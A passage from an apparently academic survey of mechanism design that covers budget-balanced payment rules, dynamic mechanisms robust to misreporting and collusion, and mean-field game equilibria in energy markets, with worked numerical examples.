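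*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits Green and Laffont with showing that, in many settings, no mechanism can make truthfulness a dominant strategy, be efficient, and have payments that sum to exactly zero, even without the participation constraint. Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker extended this result to economies in which people trade goods they already own.

Knowing something about the total gain can resolve the conflict. In Nakamura's model, n parties can have all four properties if the coordinator knows that the largest possible total gain is either zero or between (n − 1)/n·r and r, for some number r. With two parties and r = 100, a nonzero gain must lie between 50 and 100. Each party then pays 50 and receives the other's reported value of the chosen option, so each ends up with the total gain minus 50. Neither loses, and the coordinator pays out at most what it collects. With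 100 parties, the coordinator would have to know a nonzero gain to within 1 per cent of r. For the payments to sum to exactly zero, it would have to know the gain itself. Nakamura proves that strictly less precise information is not enough in either case.

Other proposals partly relax one of the properties. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* studies auctions of several objects in which the payments can sum to exactly zero. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) allows some loss of efficiency and finds that the conflict between the properties is not too restrictive when there are many agents.

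*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) keeps the efficient plan and leaves the agents uncertain about which of several payment rules applies. Suppose the highest of three bidders owes 6 and the others owe nothing. The coordinator could announce that it will give the 6 to one of the two losers, without saying which. The payments sum to zero whichever loser receives it, and each bidder's worst case is the original pivot payment. Honest bidding remains optimal for bidders who judge a rule by its worst case. But a loser who expected to receive the refund half the time would have a reason to bid higher, since a higher bid can raise the winner's payment and so the refund.

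### Scaling the payments up

Ma and Kumar look for conditions under which a modified pivot payment can still have all four properties. They consider producers and consumers who trade electricity through a system operator, and multiply the first part of the payment by a constant c:

Tᵢ = c·S₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*(r), rⱼ).

This is still a Groves payment, so truth remains dominant and the plan efficient as long as everyone takes part. If c is too small, the operator runs a deficit, and if it is too large, some agents do better by staying out. Both requirements hold if

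(N − 1)·S / Σᵢ S₋ᵢ ≤ c ≤ S / maxᵢ S₋ᵢ,

where S is the total welfare with everyone present. Such a c exists if S and all the S₋ᵢ are positive and

(N − 1)·maxᵢ S₋ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ S₋ᵢ.

Ma and Kumar call this the market power balance condition and interpret it as requiring that no agent be too dominant or too negligible.

In their example, two producers sell a total of 1.56 units to two consumers at a clearing price of 2.73. Any c between 1.13 and 1.19 works. The table compares the payments, where negative amounts are money an agent receives.

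| Agent | Price times quantity | Pivot payment | Scaled payment, c = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer 1 | −2.36 | −2.64 | −2.40 |
| Producer 2 | −1.90 | −2.08 | −1.78 |
| Consumer 1 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| Consumer 2 | 2.82 | 2.43 | 2.60 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0 | −0.95 | 0.09 |

With a factor of 1.14, the largest difference from price times quantity is close to its minimum of 0.22. With a factor of 1.18, every agent pays or receives an amount within 6 per cent of price times quantity.

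The scaled rule amounts to pivot payments plus an entry fee of (c − 1)·S₋ᵢ. The agents that add least to the market have the highest S₋ᵢ, so those who gain least from trading pay the highest fee. When Ma and Kumar raise the second producer's costs, the range for c narrows, and at a high enough cost no constant factor works. In that case, a flat fee of 0.23 per agent would cover the deficit of 0.81 and leave every agent with a gain. In general, a flat fee works if the deficit is at most N times the smallest marginal contribution. The market power balance condition is stricter, since it limits the deficit to N − 1 times that contribution.

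Either way, the coordinator has to fix the fee without using the current reports, because an agent that could influence its own fee would have a reason to lie. Ma and Kumar suggest that an operator who runs the market every day could learn a suitable c from experience. They concede that agents might then change their behaviour over months to influence c, and they leave this problem open.

A fee becomes less necessary in large markets. Ma and Kumar prove that, for quadratic values with bounded parameters and under the balance condition, c tends to 1 and each agent's payment tends to price times quantity as N grows. The result also holds over several periods for agents with linear dynamics. With 25 copies of each agent in the example, any c between 1.0001 and 1.0049 works. The total deficit under plain pivot payments falls only from 0.95 to 0.71, but the value of trade rises from about 4.3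 to 107, and a fee of less than 0.01 per agent would cover the deficit.

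## Private information that arrives from period to period

Agents who report in every period can base their reports on what they have learned about the others from earlier prices and deliveries. The dynamic pivot mechanism still gives them an incentive to report truthfully, but it can run a deficit when agents trade with one another. Mechanisms that balance payments exactly are more vulnerable to manipulation based on this information.

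### Lies that depend on what others have revealed

The budget-balanced rule of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, which Kenneth Arrow proposed independently, gives each agent an expected-externality payment. This payment equals the effect of the agent's report on the others' value, averaged over their possible types. The other agents fund it jointly. In a single round, the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible.

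Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, show with a buyer and a seller what goes wrong over two periods. In each period, supplying x units costs the seller ½θ₁x², and only the seller knows θ₁, which lies between 1 and 2. The buyer values a unit at 1 in the first period and at θ₂ in the second, and privately learns θ₂, a number between 0 and 1, between the periods. Setting marginal value equal to marginal cost gives the efficient quantities:

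x₁ = 1/θ₁ and x₂ = θ₂/θ₁.

If the buyer reports r instead of θ₂, the seller supplies r/θ₁ units at a cost of r²/(2θ₁). The expected-externality payment charges the buyer the average of this cost, ½r²·E[1/θ₁]. A buyer who knew nothing about the seller would do best to report the truth. But the buyer has already received x₁ = 1/θ₁ units and can work out θ₁ from the delivery. The buyer therefore chooses r to maximise

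θ₂·r/θ₁ − ½r²·E[1/θ₁],

and the best report is

r = θ₂/(θ₁·E[1/θ₁]).

Suppose that 1/θ₁ is spread evenly between ½ and 1, with an average of 0.75, and that the buyer's true value is 0.6. If the buyer has met the cheapest seller, with θ₁ = 1, he reports 0.8. If he has met the most expensive one, with θ₁ = 2, he reports 0.4. He gains 0.015 by misreporting in either case, while the total value of the trade falls by 0.02 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

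The buyer thus overstates when the seller's costs are low, because the bill reflects an average seller while each increase in the report brings more units than an average seller would deliver. Athey and Segal's verbal description appears to reverse the two directions, but the formula confirms the direction given here. Such lies are called contingent deviations, since the buyer chooses the lie after learning something about the other side. A test that considers only lies planned in advance would miss them.

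### Paying for changes in the forecast

Athey and Segal's first remedy is the team mechanism, which pays each agent the value that the others actually get, according to their reports, instead of an average. The buyer then pays this particular seller's second-period cost, r²/(2θ₁), and maximises θ₂·r/θ₁ − r²/(2θ₁). The best report is θ₂ whatever θ₁ is, so learning θ₁ no longer helps the buyer. Truthful reporting meets the ex post standard because each agent's utility equals total welfare.

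The drawback is the cost, because if N agents each receive the whole welfare, the coordinator must add N − 1 times that amount. In the example, with θ₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 2/(3θ₁), which is 0.67 for the cheapest seller.

Passing each payment on to the other party would save the subsidy, but it can give that party a reason to misreport. A seller who reports a cost of s receives the buyer's expected value over both periods, 4/(3s), and has expected costs of 2θ₁/(3s²), so reporting the true cost, θ₁, is optimal. If the seller also receives the buyer's payment, which averages 1/(6s), a lower reported cost brings in extra money, and the best report becomes 8/9 of θ₁. A seller with a cost of 2 would report about 1.78.

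The balanced team mechanism removes the average from the payment. The buyer pays the seller

(r² − 1/3)/(2s),

where 1/3 is the average of θ₂². The buyer's incentive is the same as before, because the new term does not depend on r. For the seller, the payment now averages zero for every s, provided that the buyer is honest. A seller who lies can change how widely the payment varies but not what it brings in on average. The buyer can pay the seller's 4/(3s) for a simpler reason: the seller's report fixes the amount before the buyer reports anything. The payments sum to zero, and a fixed transfer that depends on no report can divide the surplus differently.

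With more agents and periods, the coordinator keeps a forecast of everyone's total value. When agent i makes a new report, the coordinator computes how much it changes the forecast of the others' combined value, pays i this amount, and charges the others equal shares. An honest report changes the forecast by zero on average, because today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. The others therefore expect to pay zero on average, whatever they have reported in the past. Truthful reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that after any history, honesty is best for an agent who holds reasonable beliefs about the others and expects them to be honest.

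The argument requires independent types, because a seller who privately knew that the buyer's value would be high would expect to receive money, and to receive more of it after understating the cost. Athey and Segal also show that agents will follow the rules without outside enforcement if they are patient enough and their types follow a random process whose long-run distribution doesn't depend on its starting point.

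### How agents can trade against the forecast

Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, objects that with three or more agents the honest equilibrium is fragile. For example, suppose a project would cost Green 6 and benefit Blue and Red, who will each value it at either 4 or 1. The project is worth doing only if both values turn out to be 4. In each round, Blue and Red each report the current probability that their own value will be 4. Suppose this probability is ½ for each of them at the start and still ½ after the first round of reports, and that both learn their values just before the second round.

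If Blue raises its reported probability, the project becomes more likely, and the others lose 2 on balance whenever Red's value is also 4. The mechanism therefore pays Blue

2 × (Red's previous report) × (Blue's previous report − Blue's new report).

Blue in effect buys and sells probability at a price that depends on Red's last report. If Red has just reported 0, the price is zero. Claiming a probability of 1 then never hurts Blue, and it helps if the project goes ahead. The honest strategy is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

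Once Red expects Blue to respond in this way, Red gains by reporting 0 in the first round. Red receives ½, and Blue's claim then leaves the decision to Red, so Red's expected payoff rises from 1 to 2. The same reasoning applies to Blue, so both report 0, collect ½ each, and then both report 1 at no charge. With three agents, Blue and Red each expect 2.75 instead of 1, and Green expects −6.5 instead of −1.5. The project always goes ahead, and total welfare falls from 0.5 to −1. With more rounds, Blue and Red could do this repeatedly, selling when the price is 2 and buying back when it is 0.

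Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium in this example, consistent with Athey and Segal's theorem. The objection concerns whether agents would play it. Honesty is optimal only for an agent who is certain that the others' latest reports are the best available forecasts. Csóka argues that if there is even a small chance that Blue knows slightly more about Red than Red's last report reveals, Blue and Red alternate between high and low reports in every equilibrium. This manipulation fails when there are only two agents, as in Athey and Segal's own example, because each would be paying for the other's gain.

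The pivot family has a related weakness, which is that it can have inefficient equilibria. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, gives a second-price auction in which one bidder's value is 0 or 2 and the other's is 1 or 3. If the first always bids 0 and the second always bids 3, neither can gain by changing, but the second wins even when the values are 2 and 1. In a one-period auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, which gives agents a reason to avoid this equilibrium. Honesty is not a dominant strategy in the dynamic version. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, shows that removing weakly dominated strategies can then leave only inefficient equilibria, under both the dynamic pivot mechanism and the balanced team mechanism.

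### Payoffs that others cannot reduce

Csóka proposes repairing the balanced team mechanism with two changes. First, the coordinator processes new reports one at a time, evaluating each against the latest reports of everyone already processed. Second, agents who gain or lose from a report settle directly with the reporter instead of splitting the payment equally. If Blue's report raises Red's forecast by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays Blue 15 and Blue pays Green 5.

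An honest agent's expected payoff, counting the payments so far, then never changes on average:

1. When the agent's own news arrives, the forecast of its value moves up or down, but by zero on average.
2. When somebody else's report moves that forecast, the payment cancels the change exactly.

Each honest agent is therefore guaranteed its initial expected payoff, whatever the others do. These guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest total that all the agents together can reach. No group can gain by lying together, because the agents outside it still get their guaranteed payoffs, which leaves nothing extra for the group. For the same reason, as Csóka and colleagues point out, every Nash equilibrium gives the same payoffs. In the cable example, averaging over the order of the reports makes the price of probability the same for buying and selling, so Blue and Red gain nothing by alternating.

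Csóka illustrates the difference with three agents who each value a project at −6 or 10 with equal probability. The project goes ahead if at least two of them report 10. Suppose the first agent's value is −6, the second's is 10, and they agree to both report 10. The table shows their combined payoff.

| Third agent's report | Expected-externality payments: honest | Expected-externality payments: joint lie | Pairwise payments: honest | Pairwise payments: joint lie |
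|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Under expected-externality payments, the pair gains no matter what the third agent reports. Under pairwise payments averaged over all orders of the reports, the pair always loses 1. In *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, Safronov arrives at the same idea of having each pair of agents compensate one another for the effects of their reports.

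The guarantee holds on average over an agent's own possible types. In the example, every honest agent is guaranteed an expected payoff of 3 before learning its type. But an agent whose value is −6, while the others report −6 and 10, pays 3 for a project that does not happen. Agents must therefore sign up before they learn their types. The exact result also requires that each new piece of private information be independent of everything the others know, and that the coordinator know everyone's initial type.

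Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, drops the last requirement but guarantees less. In one example, three people compete for a single good. The first one's value is spread evenly between 2 and 14, the second's between 5 and 11, and the third's is exactly 8. Each first reports their distribution and later the value itself. They can secure 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 respectively by reporting honestly, or 9.5 in total, while the efficient allocation is worth 9.94 on average. Csóka claims that nobody will accept less than they could secure by honesty, not that people will report truthfully. Every equilibrium here therefore reaches at least 9.5, or about 96 per cent of the maximum.

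A second version works without money, for a good that the same people share over many rounds. Each agent has a budget of virtual payments, and the mechanism excludes an agent who overdraws it. The guarantees approach the same level per round, but slowly. By Csóka's formula, the first agent can secure only about 1,412 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 3,667 at that level. After a million rounds the shortfall is about 4 per cent. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to another mechanism without money, using a policy that depends on an agent's remaining budget and the number of rounds left. Its guarantees hold against a coalition of all the other agents.

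Csóka describes a tender for projects in which the coordinator must also choose the participants. Each candidate offers a contract that states its payment after every possible sequence of reports and results. The coordinator then picks the offers, and the way of running the project, that give the best worst-case result. The tender has been proved exactly efficient when competition is perfect or when the candidates know one another's initial types. Otherwise candidates can ask for more than they need, as bidders do in a pay-as-bid auction, and the tender may select the wrong team.

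### Layered payments for linear agents

None of the mechanisms for repeated reports so far makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. Ma and Kumar explain the difficulty with agents whose states change at random. Suppose the coordinator asks for everyone's current state in every period and charges each agent for its expected effect on the others from then on. One agent may lie about its state today and report the true state tomorrow. Today's plan and payments then rest on a forecast that tomorrow's report contradicts. Another agent may do better by lying in response, so truth-telling is a best response to truthful reporting by the others, but not to every strategy they could use.

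Ma and Kumar find an exception for agents with linear dynamics, quadratic values and Gaussian noise, that is, normally distributed random shocks to the state. Each agent's state follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where u is the energy it receives and w is the shock. Its value in each period is q·x² + r·u², with q at most zero and r negative. The energy that agents receive and give up must sum to zero in every period.

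The coordinator asks each agent for its latest shock instead of its state. It then works out how the group should respond to these shocks in all remaining periods, assuming no further shocks, and adds this response to the existing plan. Each round of shocks therefore adds a layer to the plan. The payment in that round is a Groves payment for that layer alone, so it charges each agent for the layer's effect on the others, given the earlier layers.

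Suppose two households have batteries, and each wants its battery at a target level. A deviation of x costs a household x², and sending or receiving u units costs it u². If a shock leaves the first household 4 units above its target and the second on target, it is best for the first to send the second 1 unit. The deviations are then 3 and 1, and the total cost is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, compared with 16 if nothing moves. After a shock of −4, the second household would send 1 unit to the first. The transfer is proportional to the shock, so if the shock averages zero, the expected transfer is also zero.

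This is what separates today's report from future payoffs. Let A be the deviation that follows from the layers up to today, and let B be the change that tomorrow's layer will add. The expected cost is

E[(A + B)²] = A² + 2A·E[B] + E[B²].

Since E[B] is zero, the middle term disappears. The last term does not depend on A, because the size of the optimal response per unit of shock depends only on the parameters. Today's report therefore affects the agent's payoff only through today's layer, and honesty is optimal for a single layer by the usual Groves argument. Ma and Kumar extend this result to the whole horizon by working backwards from the last period.

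The result is weaker than ordinary dominance. An honest report today is best whatever the others report today, but the proof assumes that everybody, including the agent itself, will report honestly from tomorrow on. This assumption is justified only if agents expect one another to play dominant strategies whenever they exist. The separation also fails if physical limits bind. If the second household's battery were nearly full, it could give 1 unit but not take 1, so the average response to tomorrow's shock would depend on how full today's plan had left the battery. For non-Gaussian shocks, Ma and Kumar prove only that the mechanism achieves the best result available with linear responses.

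The coordinator must also know every agent's a, b, q and r. Ma and Kumar suggest learning them in a day-ahead market, where a single lump-sum payment makes truthful reporting optimal, and using them in the real-time market the next day. Their own counterexample casts doubt on this. Four agents report their parameters at the start and their shocks over four periods. If the first agent claims q = −1.3 instead of −1 and then always reports a shock of zero, its expected utility rises from 0.629 to 0.631. The gain is only 0.3 per cent, but it shows that agents may misreport their parameters if they know the coordinator will use them again. The day-ahead proof doesn't rule this out because it counts only the day-ahead payoffs.

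Ma and Kumar conjecture that no mechanism can both make truth-telling a dominant strategy and achieve efficiency when the agents' parameters are unknown. They make the same conjecture for general random dynamics, even when the coordinator knows all the parameters. They prove neither conjecture in their paper, and until someone settles them, designers have to use weaker standards for such agents.

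### What a large population changes

Much of this trouble comes from one agent learning something important about another. In the buyer–seller example, the buyer learns the only seller's cost from the first delivery. If the buyer instead draws on N sellers with independent costs, the first deliveries reveal the average of 1/θ₁ across sellers, and the buyer's best report becomes the true value times the ratio of this average to its expected value of 0.75.

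| Sellers | Typical size of the best lie | Average gain, as a share of the buyer's honest payoff in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.037% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.00037% |

The buyer still learns the average, but it is very close to what the buyer expected. The same holds for a market with one price per period. If thousands of agents receive independent shocks, the coordinator can predict total demand at any given prices almost exactly, and so can announce all the prices at the start. Later prices and deliveries then give agents no useful information about one another.

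What remains is each agent's own uncertainty. Let Jₖ(x) be the most that a price taker in state x can expect from period k on. The agent solves

Jₖ(x) = maxₐ {V(x, a) − pₖ·a + E[Jₖ₊₁(f(x, a, w))]},

where f gives the next state and w is a random shock to it. This is a dynamic program, which the agent solves backwards from the last period. The other agents appear in it only through the prices.

In the charging example, suppose that each owner expects a second target of 6 but learns after the first period that it is either 5 or 7. At the prices of 2 and 1, every owner buys 3 units in the first period. In the second, owners with the low target buy 1 unit and those with the high target buy 3. With 1,000 owners, second-period demand averages 2,000 units, far below the capacity of 3,000, with a standard deviation of 32. Owners do not need to report what they learn, because the fixed price leads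 each of them to the efficient purchase.

A period in which average demand equals capacity needs a reserve. If 10,000 owners with the same spread of targets wanted 3 units each on average, demand would average 30,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and a reserve of 1 per cent would cover three standard deviations. This reserve is the remaining inefficiency from announcing prices in advance.

### Shocks that hit everyone

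A cold evening raises everybody's needs at once, so adding more households does not average this out. Suppose the second target is 6 on a normal evening and 8 on a cold one, one evening in four is cold, and everyone learns the weather after the first period. The coordinator sets the first price so that each owner buys 3 units in the first period.

| Second-period price | First-period price | Second-period purchase, normal evening | Second-period purchase, cold evening |
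|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 2 | 2 | 4, one third too much |
| always 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 if normal, 2 if cold | 2.25 | 2 | 3 |

With a fixed price of 1, the network is overloaded on cold evenings. A fixed price of 2 avoids this, but on every normal evening owners forgo a unit worth 1.5 to them that would have cost 1 to supply. Only a price that depends on the weather gives the efficient plan on both cold and normal evenings.

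The coordinator can publish a price for each event in advance or announce each period's price as it arrives. A complete list soon becomes impractical. If each hour of a day can be normal or cold, the last hour has nearly 17 million possible histories. Resetting the price is simpler, but first-period demand then depends on owners' beliefs, because it equals 4 − p₁ plus the second price they expect. The efficient first price of 2.25 assumes that they expect 1.25 on average. If they all expected a price of 1, they would leave 8 per cent of first-period capacity idle. If they all expected 2, they would exceed capacity by 25 per cent. A coordinator who resets prices therefore also needs to publish a credible forecast of later prices.

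Public events such as the weather do not undermine honest reporting, because the rules can depend on them directly. The prior-free version of Csóka's mechanism allows for such events. Common shocks that agents observe only privately are harder to handle. If a household knows that its own unusual need is a sign of its neighbours' needs, it no longer expects an average bill of zero under the balanced team mechanism, and it may gain by misreporting.

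Correlation also lets the coordinator check one agent's report against others'. If one household reports a cold home and all its neighbours report warm ones, the coordinator can score each report by how well it predicts the neighbours' reports, and reward high scores. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* derives conditions under which such scores support honesty when there are finitely many types. When types vary continuously, a fixed quadratic score may not deter very small lies, because the penalty shrinks faster than the possible gain. The paper also finds that choosing the best information to publish in each period separately may not produce the best policy overall, because publishing changes how agents act and report later.

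### Agents who come and go

Repetition can help a coordinator who must balance the budget. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100. If the coordinator pays them so that each ends up with the whole gain from trade, telling the truth is optimal for both, and the subsidy averages 35 per day. The coordinator can charge each of them a fee for joining to recover the subsidy. But a seller with value 80 or a buyer with value 20 expects to gain only 10, so the two fees bring in at most 20 and the coordinator loses at least 15.

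Now suppose the two trade on two days, with a new object and new independent values on the second day, and sign a contract for both days on the first day. Even the least eager trader expects to gain 10 on the first day and 35 on the second, and will pay 45 to join. The fees bring in 90, which is more than the subsidy of 70. The coordinator earns more because it sells access to the second day before the traders know their second-day values.

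*Ready to trade?* (Garrett, 2016) shows that this advantage disappears if traders privately know when they become ready to sign. The coordinator must then let people join on the second day too, for a fee of at most 10. A trader who is ready on the first day can wait, see the new value, and expect a gain of 35 − 10 = 25. Nobody will therefore pay more than 45 − 25 = 20 on the first day, so the fees bring in at most 40 and the deficit is 30, the same as for two separate one-day mechanisms. Garrett proves this for values that may persist over time, and finds that efficient trade without a deficit requires at least one date on which a gain from trade is certain once both sides have arrived.

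Which results apply depends on whether a household arrives when it signs the contract or when it first plugs in its car. If all households sign in January and plug in their cars at unpredictable times during the year, the plug-in times are part of their changing types. Bergemann and Välimäki extend their mechanism to agents who are inactive at first, and Athey and Segal suggest the same extension for theirs. Garrett's result applies to households that cannot sign until later, for example because they have not yet moved to the neighbourhood or noticed the offer.

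According to Csóka, the dynamic pivot mechanism and the pairwise payments allow agents to leave and return, but the balanced team mechanism does not. Its incentives rely on every agent staying to pay its share of the others' payments, and an agent who expects to owe a large amount would rather be absent when it is due.

A large market with one price per period avoids most of these problems. The coordinator sells capacity at or above its marginal cost, so it needs no joining fees, and a newcomer can buy at the current prices. A price taker has no reason to hide its arrival, because hiding only removes purchases it could have made at the same prices. If 10,000 owners each plug in during a given hour with a probability of 30 per cent, independently, the number of cars has a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 46. But if half the town is out at a football match until ten and everyone then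 comes home at once, arrivals are a common shock, and the price for that hour has to depend on the match.

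## Equilibrium when each agent responds to the population average

A coordinator can also manage without reports. It publishes a rule that ties each period's price to what the average agent does, and every household then makes its own plan. To plan well, a household must forecast the average, which depends on the other households' plans. Mean-field games model this situation. The mean field is the average state or action of a population, or more generally its whole distribution, and each agent responds to it without noticeably changing it. Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, and independently Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, introduced these games in the mid-2000s using an idea from statistical physics.

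### A forecast that comes true

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bathers who choose where to put their towels on a beach. A bather loses one unit of reward per unit of distance from the ice-cream stall, plus the logarithm of the density of towels at the chosen spot. In equilibrium nobody wants to move, so all spots must be equally good, and the density one unit away from the stall must be 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the density at the stall. Each bather's spot is then the best one given the crowd (optimality), and the crowd is the one that these choices produce (consistency).

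Li, Zhang and Zhao (2017), in *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization*, study a version with many periods. Agents in this literature minimise costs instead of maximising values, and agent i's cost is

E[Vᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + F(x̄)·xᵢ + G(x̄)].

Here uᵢ is the agent's plan of actions, xᵢ is the resulting path of its state, and x̄ is the average path of the population. Vᵢ is the agent's own cost. F(x̄), the coupling term, acts as a list of prices, one per period, and the dot means that the agent pays each price times its own quantity. G(x̄) is a cost or rebate that depends only on the average. The same formulas work if the average action replaces the average state, as it does when the price depends on purchases. The equilibrium is a loop with three steps:

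1. Assume a price path y.
2. Let each agent choose the plan that minimises E[Vᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + y·xᵢ].
3. Work out the expected average path m that these plans produce. The assumption was right if y = F(m).

In a one-period example, suppose every agent would like 6 units of power and chooses x units to minimize its discomfort, ½(x − 6)², plus its payment. If the average agent takes m units, supply costs ½m² per agent, and a coordinator recovers exactly this cost by charging m/2 per unit. If the agents expect an average of 3, they expect a price of 1.5, and each takes 4.5 units. If they expect 5, each takes 3.5. Their forecast is correct only if they expect an average of 4, which gives a price of 2.

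### What one agent can gain by deviating

Agents who plan this way ignore their own effect on the average and its random fluctuations around the expected path. Li and colleagues prove that the solution of the loop is still an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game. No agent can lower its expected cost by more than ε by changing its plan while the others keep theirs, and ε is at most of order 1/√N. ε-Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard than ε-dominance.

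The proof bounds the two effects separately. One agent changes the average by order 1/N, and F has bounded slope, so the price changes by the same order. The average of N independent paths typically differs from its expected value by order 1/√N. If nothing is random, or if F is linear so that the fluctuations cancel in expectation, only the first effect remains and ε shrinks like 1/N.

In the example, an agent can lower the price slightly by taking less than 4 units. The best such deviation reduces its cost of 10 by 2/(N(N + 1)), which is 0.018 with 10 agents and 0.0002 with 100.

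### Why the equilibrium is usually inefficient

When everyone takes 4 units, the cost per head is 10, of which 2 is discomfort and 8 is supply. If everyone took 3 units, each part would be 4.5 and the total would be 9. Nobody has a reason to cut back alone, because a buyer pays 2 for a unit that costs 4 to supply. The other agents bear the remaining 2, since one more unit raises the price by 1/(2N) for each of the N agents, who buy 4 units each.

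The price of anarchy is the ratio of the cost per agent in equilibrium to the lowest possible cost, here 10/9, or about 1.11. It can be far higher when agents' targets depend on the average state, as in Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2012), *Social Optima in Mean Field LQG Control*. As this dependence approaches a critical strength, the equilibrium cost can grow without bound, while the lowest possible cost stays bounded. For a one-period example, suppose that each agent wants to be at 1.9m + 1, where m is the average, and that its cost is ½(x − 1.9m − 1)² + ½x². In equilibrium everyone chooses 10, the target is 20, and each agent's cost is 100. If everyone chose 0, each agent's cost would be 0.5.

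In the beach example, the equilibrium happens to be efficient. An extra bather at a spot with density ξ adds 1/ξ to the loss of each of ξ neighbours, so the total added loss to others is 1 at every spot. Bathers who ignore this loss therefore still choose the efficient spots.

### The welfare problem that an equilibrium solves

An equilibrium that fails to minimise the agents' total cost may still minimise something else. To find out what, Li and colleagues add a virtual supplier who delivers the average z at a cost φ(z), and consider the problem

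minimise E[Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ)] + φ(z), subject to z = (1/N)·Σᵢ E[xᵢ].

The function φ is chosen so that ∇φ(z) = N·F(z), where F is the coupling term. Such a φ is easy to find when each period's price depends only on that period's average. If the price in period s also responds to the average in period t, φ exists only if the price in t responds equally to the average in s.

Their main theorem assumes strong duality, meaning that the duality gap is zero and some price list attains the bound. Every solution of the modified problem is then a mean-field equilibrium. To see why, attach a price list λ to the constraint. The problem splits into N + 1 separate ones:

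- agent i minimises E[Vᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + λ·xᵢ];
- the virtual supplier minimises φ(z) − Nλ·z.

The supplier chooses z so that ∇φ(z) = Nλ, which means F(z) = λ. The two conditions together form the loop, with λ as the assumed price path. The proof does not require convex costs or divisible actions, so it also covers appliances that are on or off, provided the duality gap is zero.

With the average-cost price, F(m) is m/2, so φ(m) is N·¼m². The equilibrium therefore minimises ½(x − 6)² + ¼m² per head, which counts only half of the supply cost, so it would be optimal if power cost half as much as it does.

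Unlike an earlier result on electric cars by Deori and colleagues, the theorem does not rely on the game being a potential game, in which one function tracks every agent's gain from changing its plan. Li and colleagues give an example with cost (xᵢ − 1)² + xᵢ·log x̄, which their theorem covers even though the game is not a potential game.

### Charging the marginal cost of the average

A coordinator can use the theorem to choose the coupling term. If the true supply cost is c(m) per head, the modified problem is the true welfare problem when φ(m) = N·c(m). The coupling term must then be the gradient of c, so in each period the coordinator charges the marginal cost at the population average.

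In the example, the marginal cost is m. Each agent takes 6 − m units, so the average is 3 and the total cost is 9 per agent.

| Price per unit | Units per agent | Discomfort | Supply cost | Total cost per head | Payment per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| m/2 (average cost) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| m (marginal cost) | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |

Before any rebate, an agent's cost is 13.5, including the payment, under the marginal-cost price and 10 under the average-cost price. Agents benefit from the marginal-cost price only if the coordinator returns the surplus of 4.5 per head. An equal rebate barely affects incentives in a large population, and it is a G term because it depends only on the average.

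Li and colleagues apply the theorem to a model of electric car charging. Owners pay a price of 2γ(z + c), where z is the average charging plan, and dislike deviating from z. This dislike does not make the equilibrium inefficient. One owner's change of plan moves the average closer to some owners' plans and further from others, and these effects cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. If the price is the marginal cost of supply, the equilibrium minimises the true total of deviation and supply costs.

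A hard capacity limit is harder to handle because the price has to jump at the limit. The coordinator can approximate the jump with a steep price rule. In the charging example from the earlier sections, average first-period demand is 5 − p₁ when the second-period price is 1, and capacity is 3 units per owner. If the first-period price is 1 up to an average demand of 3 and rises by 99 for each unit above that, the equilibrium has an average demand of 3.01 and a price of 1.99, close to the efficient values of 3 and 2.

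The steep rule also gives each owner more influence over the price. With 100 owners, an owner who buys one unit less lowers the price by 0.99 and gains 1.49, so the equilibrium is a poor prediction of what owners would do. With 10,000 owners, the best deviation gains 0.0004. This influence is less of a problem in the uniform-price mechanism, because the other owners' purchases adjust to the new price.

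### When an equilibrium exists and is unique

The coupling term is monotone if (F(m) − F(m′))·(m − m′) ≥ 0 for all average paths m and m′, which roughly means that prices rise with the average. Li and colleagues prove that the theorem then holds in both directions, so every mean-field equilibrium also solves the modified welfare problem. An equilibrium exists if and only if strong duality holds. Under some technical conditions, strong duality holds when agents' own costs are convex, their dynamics are linear and the limits on their actions are convex. The equilibrium is unique if the modified problem is strictly convex, as it is when every agent's own cost is strictly convex in its plan.

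When the price falls as the population average rises, there can be several equilibria. Suppose that a bus ride is worth 4 to every commuter and that the marginal cost of a ride falls steadily from 5 when nobody rides to 1 when everybody does. If the fare equals marginal cost, commuters who expect an empty bus expect to pay 5 and don't ride, while commuters who expect a full bus expect to pay 1 and do. It is better for everybody to ride, since the average cost is then 3 per rider, but marginal-cost pricing alone does not ensure this outcome. The fare of 1 would also cover only a third of the cost.

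Some games without a monotone coupling term still have a single equilibrium. In an example from Li and colleagues, reduced to one period, an agent's cost is x² + κ·x·sin(m), where m is the forecast population average, and its best response is −½κ·sin(m). If κ is below 2, a change in the forecast changes the response by a smaller amount, so only one forecast can be correct. Strong duality holds in their example, so this equilibrium is also the optimum of the modified problem.

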